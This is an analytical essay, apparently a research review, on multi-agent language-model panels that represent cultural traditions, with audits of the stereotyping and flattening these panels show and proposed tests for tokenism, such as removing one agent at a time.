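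The Western list also includes both utilitarianism and individual rights, which can conflict. Many utilitarians would override a person's right if the total benefit were large enough, while defenders of individual rights deny that a large benefit is sufficient. An agent that holds both values has no settled position on the question about sacrificing rights for the greater good.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark may miss diversity within cultures. They also cite earlier work in which models used the word "traditional" far more often for non-Western cultures than for Western countries. They tested the importance of the personas by removing them completely, so the effect of the value lists alone is unknown. An easy way to measure it would be to delete the lists and keep the biographies.

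### Two disputes inside traditions

One WorldView-Bench question asks whether science and religion can coexist harmoniously. Two of the best-known Muslim thinkers disagreed about a closely related question. In *The Incoherence of the Philosophers*, al-Ghazali (died 1111) attacked twenty positions of philosophers such as Ibn Sina. He judged three of them to be unbelief: that the world has always existed, that God does not know particular things as particulars, and that there is no bodily resurrection. He also denied that causes necessitate their effects, arguing that when fire touches cotton, God makes the cotton burn and could do otherwise. But he accepted the astronomers' explanation of eclipses and warned that people who dispute it in the name of religion harm religion.

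Ibn Rushd (died 1198), a judge and philosopher from Córdoba, answered al-Ghazali in *The Incoherence of the Incoherence*, arguing that to deny causes is to deny that knowledge is possible. In the *Decisive Treatise*, he argued that the Quran's call to reflect on the world makes philosophy a duty for people capable of it. He also held that scholars should reinterpret a passage of scripture if its apparent meaning conflicts with a proof.

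Both men were trained in Islamic law and appealed to the Quran. An agent that follows only al-Ghazali can present at most one side of their dispute. A list of values such as faith, morality and justice helps even less, because both men accepted all three and the list leaves out what they disagreed about.

The question of whether wealthy nations should aid poorer ones raises a similar problem for the Eastern agent. Mozi, a Chinese thinker of the fifth century BCE, argued that people should care about other families and states as they do about their own. He judged practices by whether they increased wealth, population and social order, and opposed expensive funerals because they failed this test. The Confucian philosopher Mencius replied that impartial care amounts to denying one's own father. For Mencius, care begins in the family and weakens as it extends outwards.

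A follower of Mozi would have a direct argument for foreign aid, while a follower of Mencius could support it but would put obligations to people closer to them first. An agent given only the idea that the East values collectivism could not explain this difference. Mozi's position also resembles utilitarianism, which Tan and colleagues list only for the West. His school disappeared more than 2,000 years ago, so leaving it out of a fifty-word draft is defensible, but Mencius developed part of his ethics in opposition to it.

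How well models represent living people also varies within a religion. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini strongly misrepresented Shia, Sunni, Jain and Parsi identities in a test about India, while Hindu, Sikh and Sufi identities showed the opposite trend. Many Sufis are also Sunni, so one person could belong to both a group the model represents badly and one it represents well. A single score for an "Islamic" agent would hide this difference.

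### Persona audits and their human comparisons

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky based their audit on markedness, the linguistic idea that speakers often leave the default case unlabelled and label departures from it, as when people say "female engineer" for a woman but just "engineer" for a man. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions of imaginary people, covering 15 combinations of race and gender. They looked for words that were significantly more common in one group's descriptions than in those of the unmarked groups, which they took to be white people and men.

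GPT-4 described a white man as having pale skin that reddens if he forgets his sunscreen. It described a Middle Eastern non-binary person as having eyeliner in the style of "ancient Egyptian royalty" and hair like desert sand. The researchers removed explicit references to race and gender from the descriptions and trained a simple classifier to guess the group from the remaining words. The classifier was right for 96 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions and 92 per cent of GPT-3.5's.

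Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' personas with ones people had written from the same prompt. Using existing lists of stereotypical words, they found more such words in the models' Black and white personas than in the human-written ones. The models used only the listed words that seemed positive, such as "tall" and "athletic", while people used a wider range. An audit of tone would therefore have missed the problem, which is a further reason not to treat the multiplex panel's positive tone as evidence of fairness. The word lists were also unreliable, since GPT-3.5's white personas contained more words from the Black list than its Black personas did, so the researchers preferred to compare groups directly.

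An Islamic jurist has good reason to mention the Quran, so distinctive vocabulary is not always a fault in a cultural agent. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) therefore uses two criteria for caricature, individuation and exaggeration. *Shachi* (2025) summarises individuation as whether a persona's answers differ from those of a default persona, and exaggeration as how far the answers amplify features associated with the persona and topic. A useful cultural agent needs individuation without much exaggeration. The value diversity score measures something like individuation, so a caricature could raise it.

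With GPT-4, caricature was most likely for political and marginalised groups, and for general, uncontroversial topics. Such topics may lead to caricature because they suggest nothing particular for a persona to say, so the model relies on the persona's identity instead. If so, asking every agent on a panel every question encourages caricature.

*Stereotypically Yours* (2026) describes later research with similar findings. In one study, models used words such as "immigrant" and "kimchi" to mark Asian personas. In another, speakers of African American English preferred a model that used Standard American English, and participants described models that used their own groups' language as "unnatural" and "a mockery". Imitating a group's supposed way of speaking can therefore make an agent less acceptable to that group.

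Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared models with people on a larger scale in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. Their 3,200 participants covered 16 demographic identities in the United States. Some answered as themselves, and others as they imagined members of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, took on the same identities and gave 100 answers to each question. The researchers measured whether the models' answers were closer to what group members wrote or to outsiders' imitations.

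On a question about what it is like to have a given identity in America, the personas below were closer to the imitations in most of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models):

| Persona | Significantly closer to outsiders' imitations |
|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 |

When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, for example, it wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border. The danger depends on both the group and the question. On political questions, the white persona was closer to the imitations in only 15 of 48 comparisons, and there was no clear effect when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to reword it positively.

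Wang and colleagues think the cause is that writers rarely state their own identity, so text that names a group often comes from outsiders. This could affect an agent instructed to represent "Indigenous values", since much of the text using that phrase is by non-Indigenous writers. But Al-Ghazali wrote under his own name, so naming him may lead a model towards material from inside the tradition. Neither multiplex study tested this. Wan and colleagues found a related problem in model-written interviews, where the interviewer, not the person from the culture, sounded like an outsider.

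The evidence that models flatten groups is broader. All four models gave less varied answers than people with the same identity on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the five opinion categories. This is a serious problem for a panel with one agent per tradition, because that agent's most likely answer becomes the tradition's only draft.

Wang and colleagues also asked whether prompting with identities is a good way to widen the range of answers. Other prompts, including random personas with details such as a cat called George, produced at least as wide a range as race, gender or age. A designer who only wants variety therefore doesn't need cultural identities, which are worth using only if they lead to accurate accounts of the cultures concerned.

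These audits tested old models, mostly on American identities, and newer models may do better. The argument about flattening applies to any model trained to produce likely text, but later stages of training could reduce or worsen the flattening.

### National and religious stereotypes in recent audits

*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) audits American and Saudi personas in JEV, a system that returns calibrated decisions instead of generating text. It measures how far the personas differ in the same direction as the two countries really do, and how far the difference between the personas is from the real difference overall.

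An invented example shows why both measures are necessary. Suppose people in two countries differ by 10 points on one scale and not at all on another, while the personas differ by 9 and 6 points on those scales. The personas reproduce 90 per cent of the real difference, but their combined error across the two scales is √(1² + 6²) = 6.1 points, or 61 per cent of the real difference.

JEV's results in English were of this kind. Its personas covered most of the real difference in the right direction, but their overall error was about 60 per cent of that difference. Two personas with no difference between them would have had an error of 100 per cent, so the national labels did add information. The personas exaggerated the gap in indulgence (how freely a society allows people to enjoy themselves) and also erred on long-term orientation. In Arabic, they covered less of the real difference, and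 the overall error was no smaller.

*Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) examined which groups models linked to negative roles when they wrote debates. On terrorism, models assigned more than 80 per cent of the stereotyped roles to Arabs in 27 of 28 combinations of model and language. On "backwardness", GPT-4o assigned 58.4 per cent to Africans in English, compared with 20 per cent under an equal split among the groups. Western groups received less than 2 per cent in the vast majority of cases. These figures measure which group a model chooses for a role, not how often it would raise the subject unprompted.

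The language of the prompt changed which group was stereotyped most. Llama 3 assigned 85.5 per cent of its stereotypes about women's rights to Arabs when prompted in English, but 70.6 per cent to Indians when prompted in Hindi. *Mind the Gap* found that local-language prompts brought models closer to public opinion in Asia, but such prompts may also lead an agent to stereotype local people.

Religion needs particular attention. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) measured bias about gender, race and religion in six systems and four languages, and religion had the highest score in every combination of system and language. The religious part compared only Christians and Muslims, and the overall scores do not indicate which group a model favoured. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models simulated debates between Christians, Hindus, Muslims and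 Jews. The Christian side won disproportionately often with prompts in Arabic, English and Russian. The same tendency could lead a panel's Islamic or Hindu agent to give up a good argument in a debate.

### Cultural Palette's separate clusters

Cultural Palette, the system with one agent for each of five continents, shows how preparing training data can create or enlarge differences between continents. Yuan and colleagues started with PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and users born in 75 countries. They converted the conversations into numbers representing their meaning and plotted them by continent. Conversations from different continents overlapped heavily. When they did the same with answers GPT-4o had written for each continent, the plot showed five separate clusters.

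The researchers treat the clusters as a success and conclude that the overlap in PRISM shows its "limitations in capturing cultural distinctions". Another explanation is that people on different continents ask chatbots about many of the same things. The overlap does not show which explanation is right, because chatbots wrote the PRISM answers and may have given everyone similar ones.

The instructions explain much of the separation. GPT-4o wrote a first answer and was then prompted to emphasise what was unique to the continent and to look for "overlaps with other continents' cultural markers". A third prompt was for a revision that avoided any overlap. A fourth was for a check, which an answer passed only if it was free of "cultural interference", and GPT-4o could repeat the revision up to three times. In each of the 31,220 training pairs for a continent's model, the answer for that continent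 counted as better than the answer for another, so the models for two continents were unlikely to agree, even on questions where the continents' inhabitants do.

The published review prompt has a blank for the name of the continent, but some of its checks refer to Oceania whatever name is filled in. It also includes an instruction to emphasize community, tradition and local customs. The researchers may have used this version only for Oceania. If they used it for every continent, it would have pushed all the answers towards the same picture of traditional communities.

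Their answers to "What happens when we die?" show what can go wrong:

- The African answer describes ancestral spirits and reincarnation. It does not mention Christianity or Islam, the religions of most Africans.
- The Asian answer covers Hinduism, Buddhism and Japanese ancestor veneration but leaves out Islam, although more Muslims live in Asia than on any other continent.
- The European answer puts Valhalla and the Greek underworld beside the Christian heaven and hell.

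The beliefs described are all real, and an African or European reader would recognise them, but the selection is a problem. An instruction to remove overlap would tend to exclude religions with followers on several continents, because they are hard to present as unique to one. Some overlap remained, since reincarnation appears in four of the five answers.

All five answers also name their continent or its culture in the first sentence, so the clusters may partly reflect phrases such as "in Asian cultures" rather than differences in ideas. Yuan and colleagues could check this by deleting the names and plotting the answers again, much as Cheng and colleagues removed references to race and gender before training their classifier.

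There is some evidence that the process also recovered real differences. Cultural Palette's predictions correlated moderately with national survey answers, which would be unlikely if the training data were entirely invented. Most plausibly, GPT-4o started with some real knowledge of the continents and the revisions then exaggerated the differences. To estimate by how much, researchers could ask people on each continent to answer a sample of the same questions in their own words. If their answers overlapped more across continents than GPT-4o's did, the method would have produced the extra separation.

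### The case for tolerating some simplification

Supporters of panels can reply that every short answer simplifies. An encyclopedia's opening paragraph on Islamic law also leaves out most jurists, and readers do not usually complain. A single model's default answer simplifies too, but less visibly. If it gives only liberal reasons without labeling them, readers may take them for common sense. A panel at least marks the default by presenting the Western view as one among several.

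This is a good argument for naming traditions, but it does not justify every way of describing them. "Al-Ghazali, an influential jurist, required the danger to be certain" is a simplification, but it leaves room for other jurists, while "Islam requires the danger to be certain" leaves none. The accurate version is only a few words longer, so a word limit is a poor reason to use the other.

Readers of the default answer may miss a tradition's arguments altogether, while readers of a stereotyped panel may become confident in a wrong account of them. A simplified account is probably better than none for someone who will read further, but a draft about Islamic values can't replace asking a Muslim patient what they would prefer.

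### Remedies

One remedy is to use several agents for each tradition, for example one that follows al-Ghazali and another that follows Ibn Rushd. Neither Mushtaq and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues tried this. The nearest evidence is from survey prediction, where Wu and colleagues' system did much worse with one perspective per group than with several. This supports including variety within a population, but it does not show that two model-written jurists would disagree about the right things. Three agents for each of eight categories would also have only about 17 words each in a 400-word answer, so the panel would have to select the schools that matter for the question.

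Source texts could help an agent report those schools accurately if its library holds both sides of a dispute, such as *The Incoherence of the Philosophers* and the *Decisive Treatise*. Neither of the two panel studies tested this.

Wang and colleagues found that replacing "Black man" or "Black woman" in the prompt with a name common in that group, such as Darnell Pierre, often brought the answers closer to what group members wrote. Names helped less for white personas. The researchers also raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, but GPT-4's answers became incoherent before they were as varied in meaning as people's.

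Personas based on real survey respondents have better support, at least for representing populations. OG-MAR, which builds its agents this way, improved predictions over a plain model. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) turns individual people's survey answers into short descriptions of their values, samples many such personas from a country and combines the personas' answers. This improved predictions, particularly for countries whose values models represent poorly. The method replaces assumptions about a nationality with information about people, but it cannot produce an agent for medieval jurisprudence, which has no survey respondents.

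Designers can also filter the drafts. Yuan and colleagues report that people reviewed their synthetic data for cultural sensitivity, but human reviewers can overlook stereotypes that match their expectations. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) reports that, in one case, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, while another found it realistic.

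A reviewer who sees one draft at a time is especially likely to miss stereotypes that recur across drafts. It would be better to collect each agent's drafts on all 175 WorldView-Bench questions, delete the names of cultures and list the words that distinguish each agent from the others. Someone who knows the tradition could then separate the appropriate terms from the stereotypes. "Public necessity" belongs in an Islamic draft about individual rights, but if the Eastern agent used "harmony" on every topic from dress codes to artificial intelligence, the designer should rewrite its prompt.

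## Studies with people, and how to detect tokenism

Tokenism is when a panel includes a viewpoint for show and it has no effect on the substance of the answer. This can happen even when an agent describes its tradition accurately and without stereotypes. A token paragraph can look the same as an influential one, so detecting tokenism takes an experiment. Whether an answer represents a tradition fairly is a separate question, best put to people who know the tradition.

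### Older uses of the word

According to Lynn Zimmer's 1988 article *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace*, an early use of the word "tokenism" referred to schools and businesses in the American South that admitted only a few of the Black people who were qualified, hoping to satisfy desegregation orders. In *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life*, Kanter (1977) studied "skewed" groups, in which one type of person greatly outnumbers another, and used "tokens" as a technical term for the few. In her theory, tokens attract extra attention, the majority exaggerates its differences from them, and colleagues treat them as representatives of a category rather than as individuals.

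A panel with eight equal agents has no outnumbered minority, but the last part of Kanter's theory fits it well, since an Islamic agent is there only to represent a category. Equal numbers may also do little to remedy tokenism. *Tokens in the Tower*, a later test of the theory among academics, compared departments with different sex ratios. In its first study, the only measure the ratio affected was how alike people thought the members of each sex were.

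*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks participation on eight rungs by the power it gives residents rather than by their numbers. Arnstein had advised the US government on urban programmes that promised poor residents a say. The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, give residents no real part. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of tokenism, because residents can hear and speak but officials still decide. Residents gain power over the result only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

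Residents spoke up in two of her cases but changed the plan in only one, and this is the difference that matters for a panel. In Providence, Rhode Island, a city official proposed four playgrounds for the white half of a neighbourhood and two for the Black half. Black representatives objected, the official replied with a long technical explanation, and the meeting endorsed the original plan. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the programme switched to setting up credit institutions.

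### Mention, accuracy and influence

An answer can name a tradition, state its ideas accurately, and reach a conclusion influenced by those ideas. It can do any one of these without the others, as four invented passages about quarantine show.

| Passage | Names the tradition | States it accurately | Appears to affect the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic scholars value justice. Officials may impose a quarantine whenever it benefits most people. | Yes | Too vague to tell | No |
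| Al-Ghazali required the danger to be certain. Officials may impose a quarantine when the danger is likely. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Islamic law permits anything that benefits the majority, so officials may impose the quarantine. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Officials may impose a quarantine only if the danger is certain. | No | Yes | Yes |

A reference count gives full credit to the first three passages and may give none to the fourth. Judging accuracy requires comparing the passages with the tradition itself. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* similarly recommends that researchers assessing Overton pluralism check the views in an answer against views that people actually support or regard as defensible. Otherwise a model could score well by inventing a wide range of opinions.

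Influence is the hardest to judge by reading. The condition of certainty in the fourth passage may have come from the Islamic draft, but the synthesising agent might have written it without that draft.

### The removal test

The direct way to find out is to take the Islamic agent away and see what changes:

1. Run the full panel many times on one question. Record each answer's recommendation and the reasons it gives for that recommendation.
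2. Remove one cultural agent and run the panel the same number of times.
3. Compare the change with the variation between runs of the full panel.
4. Put the agent back and repeat the procedure for each of the others.

The third step matters because language models give varying answers to the same input. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a system that suggests diagnoses for rare diseases, shows how large this variation can be. The researchers removed agents that work only after another agent has ranked the possible diseases, so the removals could not affect the ranking. Yet the share of the 624 patients whose correct disease was ranked first changed by up to 2.4 percentage points. In one of these comparisons, the result changed for 57 patients, or 9 per cent. Anyone who ran a cultural panel once with an agent and once without it could easily mistake such variation for the agent's influence.

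Suppose the full panel recommends returning a disputed artifact in 17 of 20 runs, and in 9 of 20 without the Indigenous agent. With p and q as the two shares and n as the number of runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

Here the difference is 0.40 and the standard error is 0.14, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With five runs of each version, the standard error would be 0.27, and chance could plausibly explain the same difference.

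### Eight agents with 100 words each

In a hypothetical example, a panel of eight agents answers the WorldView-Bench question about returning colonial artifacts. Each agent writes 100 words, and a synthesising agent gives each draft a paragraph of equal length before adding a recommendation. It usually recommends that museums return an object only if there is proof of theft.

| Version | Runs out of 20 with this recommendation |
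|---|---|
| Full panel | 18 |
| Full panel, run again | 16 |
| Without the Western agent | 5 |
| Without any one of the other seven | 15 to 19 |

The answer could score a perfect 1.00 for evenness of references. But the designer could remove any of seven agents without changing the advice, and only the Western draft appears to matter.

This is good reason to suspect tokenism, but not proof. The African and South Asian drafts may have recommended the same rule for their own reasons. If an agent's draft agrees with the others, removing that agent won't change the panel's answer, even if the synthesising agent read the draft carefully. The test therefore needs questions on which the traditions are known to differ. For example, a charity might ask whether to keep its reserves in an account that pays interest. Islamic jurists have traditionally prohibited lending at interest, so if the panel recommends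 the account with the highest rate equally often with and without its Islamic agent, agreement between the traditions cannot explain the result.

The test records reasons because a panel may also consider a view and reject it, which is not tokenism. Suppose the Indigenous agent's draft includes the argument that some objects are ancestors rather than property, which makes proof of theft irrelevant. If the recommendation includes a reply to this argument, the reply should disappear when the agent is removed. If the argument appears only in its own paragraph and the recommendation doesn't address it, the charge of tokenism is much stronger. The disappearance of that paragraph along with the agent is not evidence of influence.

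Removing one agent at a time can also miss ideas that two drafts share. If both the Islamic and the Western liberal agents require certainty, removing either leaves the condition in place, so each appears to contribute nothing. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join. Whichever of these two joins first adds the condition, so each gets half the credit. But with eight agents, this means testing 256 combinations, compared with nine when removing one agent at a time. Removing each of the 28 possible pairs would catch most overlaps with fewer runs.

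*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on systems whose agents had specialised tasks, such as planning or writing code. Removing one agent at a time identified the most important agents as well as the more elaborate methods, and cost 2.2 to 11.9 times less. Cultural agents answering the same question probably overlap more than agents with separate jobs, so the result may not fully apply to them.

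The same study tested a shortcut that takes even less work, asking a language model to predict what would happen without an agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, the predictions disagreed with the results of actually removing the agent in 30 to 52 per cent of cases. Most of these errors were predictions that the reduced system would succeed when it failed, and a more capable model was no more reliable. Asking a synthesising agent whether it would have reached the same conclusion without the African draft is therefore a poor substitute for running the panel again without that draft.

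Removing an agent also shortens the material that the synthesising agent reads, so a designer could replace the missing draft with one of equal length from an agent with no cultural instructions. In panels with a discussion round, removing the agent before the discussion captures its influence on the other agents' revisions, which deleting its draft just before the merge would miss. If eight agents are tested, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about a third (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34), if the tests are roughly independent.

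In related experiments on cultural panels, Yuan and colleagues removed all five continental drafts at once, and Tan and colleagues compared panels with different numbers of agents. These experiments show how the drafts or the number of agents affect a score, but not whether a single tradition affects the conclusion. A test of *PublicAgent* (2025), a system that answers questions using public data, comes closer to measuring that. Its developers removed one task agent at a time, left the coordinating agent to fill the gap, and had judges compare the full and reduced reports without knowing which was which. Reports written without the analysis agent lost 76 to 100 per cent of the comparisons, depending on the model. A test for tokenism could use the same blind comparisons, but the judges would have to say whether the two answers recommend the same thing for the same reasons, rather than which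 is better.

### What people have been asked

Mushtaq and colleagues deliberately used no human answers or labels in WorldView-Bench, so their scores cannot show whether Muslim, Kenyan or Peruvian readers would recognise the views the panel attributes to them.

The largest relevant study of readers is *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 7,434 people in the United States to rate answers on 20 contested political issues, such as abortion and gun control. Each participant stated a position on four issues and read one answer about each. Some answers were a model's default reply, some argued for one side, and some gave a short paragraph to each side followed by a sentence acknowledging that reasonable people disagree.

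The two-sided answers most often achieved high and nearly equal approval from both sides. On average, approval differed by less than 5 per cent between the sides, and was less than 10 per cent below what people gave to an answer that took their own side. This suggests that readers may not resent seeing opposing views. It is not evidence for using separate agents, because GPT-5.4 wrote each two-sided answer from a single prompt.

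Approval doesn't rule out tokenism either. The two-sided answers made no recommendation, so neither side's paragraph could affect a conclusion. Participants could also notice a caricature of their own side, unlike readers new to a tradition. Stray and colleagues point out that adding a perspective can lower another group's approval and make an answer harder to read. These problems are probably worse with eight perspectives.

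Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 Americans how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views. They grouped participants by opinion and counted a group as covered if its ratings of the answer passed a threshold. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1, so on a question with five opinion groups, about two would find their view well represented. A panel has plenty of room to improve on this, and the same questionnaire could test whether it does.

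Studies across countries have asked people about their cultures, but less directly about answers that include several perspectives. *Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries with open-ended questions and analysed the replies from nine of those countries. Participants named the "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important. A model sorted their replies into categories, and the researchers compared the results with how Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku described the same countries.

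| Category | Average share of what residents mentioned |
|---|---|
| Architecture and physical spaces | 45% |
| Social practices and customs | 14% |
| Food | 7% |
| Values, norms, beliefs and morality | 7% |

Cultural agents built from lists of values therefore start from something that residents seldom mentioned. But the question residents were asked began with "artifacts", which may have made them think of buildings and objects. Values also matter more than architecture to a question about individual rights.

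GPT-4o and Claude matched residents' priorities less well in countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini showed no clear trend. With only nine countries, none of these patterns is very reliable. All three models also made nearly the same errors, with correlations above 0.97, but the study's method may explain part of this. Residents wrote short replies, whereas the models wrote long descriptions that could touch on most of the 11 main categories. If a description mentions all 11, each category gets an equal share of about 9 per cent, so any two models that write this way will seem to share the same mistakes.

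None of these studies had members of several traditions rate one merged answer from a panel. Researchers could give these readers two versions of the answer, one made with their tradition's agent and one without, and ask whether each represents their view accurately and whether that view made any difference to the advice.

### The Habermas Machine

A synthesiser can also work from the views of real people, who can then object to what it writes. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five.

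Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then produced many candidate group statements. A second model predicted how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose the best candidates. Participants ranked these statements and wrote critiques of the winner. The machine used the critiques to write new statements, and the group voted again.

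The Habermas Machine differs from most cultural panels in two ways. First, it compares many possible syntheses in a simulated election, while a typical synthesising agent writes one. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a 2026 follow-up by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, reports that this election contributed most to the approval that the statements received. A panel could copy it by having the cultural agents rank several merged answers. Second, the machine learned from people's rankings, and people then voted on the results, so their votes could show that its predictions were wrong. A panel that copied only the election would lack this check, because an Islamic agent's approval of a summary does not show that any Muslim would approve of it.

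In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote a competing statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. The raters found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly, which are the qualities that matter most for detecting tokenism.

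To measure the minority's influence, the researchers placed every opinion and statement on a numerical scale from disagreement to agreement, based on the meaning of the text. They then treated the group statement as a weighted average:

statement = w × minority position + (1 − w) × majority position

Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. In the initial statements, w was 0.29, which matched that share. After the critiques it rose to 0.36, so the revised statements gave minorities somewhat more than their share. However, a statement can move towards the minority's position without including its reasons. Participants' own opinions also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

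One part of the study resembles a removal test. In 50 further groups, 245 people wrote critiques as usual, then ranked statements from a version of the machine that had received the critiques and from one that had not. They preferred the statements informed by critiques, so the critiques changed the text in ways that participants valued. The researchers withheld all the critiques together, so the result doesn't show whether any one dissenter made a difference. Because the questions and responses are public, another team could remove one participant's opinion at a time and generate the statements again.

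Critics have questioned the goal more than the measurements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not make consensus the purpose of deliberation. The paper also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of target, training data and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. It concludes that endorsement is too weak a measure, and that participants should be able to trace, contest and change how a system represents them. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, says that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation.

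The 2024 paper anticipates part of this criticism. A group statement can describe continuing disagreement, and people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. But the machine does not check facts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine does not inform participants either. A group with mistaken beliefs may therefore get a well-written statement of them.

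### Who may speak for a tradition

Real participants speak for themselves, but nobody has appointed a cultural agent to speak for a community. The removal test can show that the Indigenous draft changed the recommendation, but not that anyone had the authority to write that draft. The people the agent claims to represent are not on any rung of Arnstein's ladder unless the designer has at least informed or consulted them. They lack what Van Liemt and colleagues call "representational agency", a community's power to define its own identity.

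How much authority an agent needs depends on what it claims. Anyone who can read al-Ghazali, whatever their religion, can check a claim about what he wrote. But a claim about what a Māori community wants done with its carvings in a foreign museum can be checked only by asking the community, because the decision belongs to them.

Control over source material matters too. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. A designer who fills an Indigenous agent's library with oral histories copied from the internet could violate a community's authority to control its data, even if every quotation is accurate. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, instead collected recordings from Māori speakers, built its own speech recognition system and kept control of the data. A community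 could run a cultural agent in the same way, choosing the agent's texts and withdrawing the agent if a panel misused its drafts. Such an agent would represent only one community, so the panel could no longer claim to represent "Indigenous" thought as a whole.

But adding people to a project does not guarantee them influence. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which developers use people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. Arnstein describes an older version, in which officials placed a few hand-picked poor residents on boards where the majority could outvote them. A company that paid one imam to read drafts for an afternoon and then advertised its panel as community-reviewed would be doing much the same. To detect tokenism, it would help to know who chose the reviewers, what the company changed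 because of them, and whether they could have stopped the release.

Choosing reviewers is also hard because people within a tradition disagree. Arnstein warned that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. A follower of al-Ghazali and a follower of Ibn Rushd might each reject a draft that the other approved, so a designer needs several reviewers and a way to publish their disagreements.

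### Whether a simulated voice is better than none

Supporters of panels can reply that real participation is often impractical. If five readers from each of eight categories spent 15 minutes on each of the 175 WorldView-Bench questions, they would need 1,750 hours. A panel could draft responses for the same categories and questions with 1,400 short model calls. Even the Habermas Machine requires people to read, write and return for another round, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives.

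*The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a use of simulation that is easier to justify. Its tool creates personas during a policy discussion to raise perspectives nobody has mentioned. The paper acknowledges that models predict minority views less well and often caricature them. But the participants can question what a persona says. If a simulated wheelchair user objects to a kerb, for example, a planning committee can measure it. Even an imperfect objection may lead participants to consult people they had forgotten.

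The reply is much weaker when the simulated voice replaces people the committee could have asked. Arnstein objected that empty participation lets those in power claim they considered all sides. A panel makes that claim easier to make, because it can produce a paragraph for every absent group in seconds. Whether a panel is still better than nothing depends partly on how many of its objections are real. To find out, researchers could show a transcript to members of the missing group and ask which objections they share, which they reject and which the persona failed to raise.
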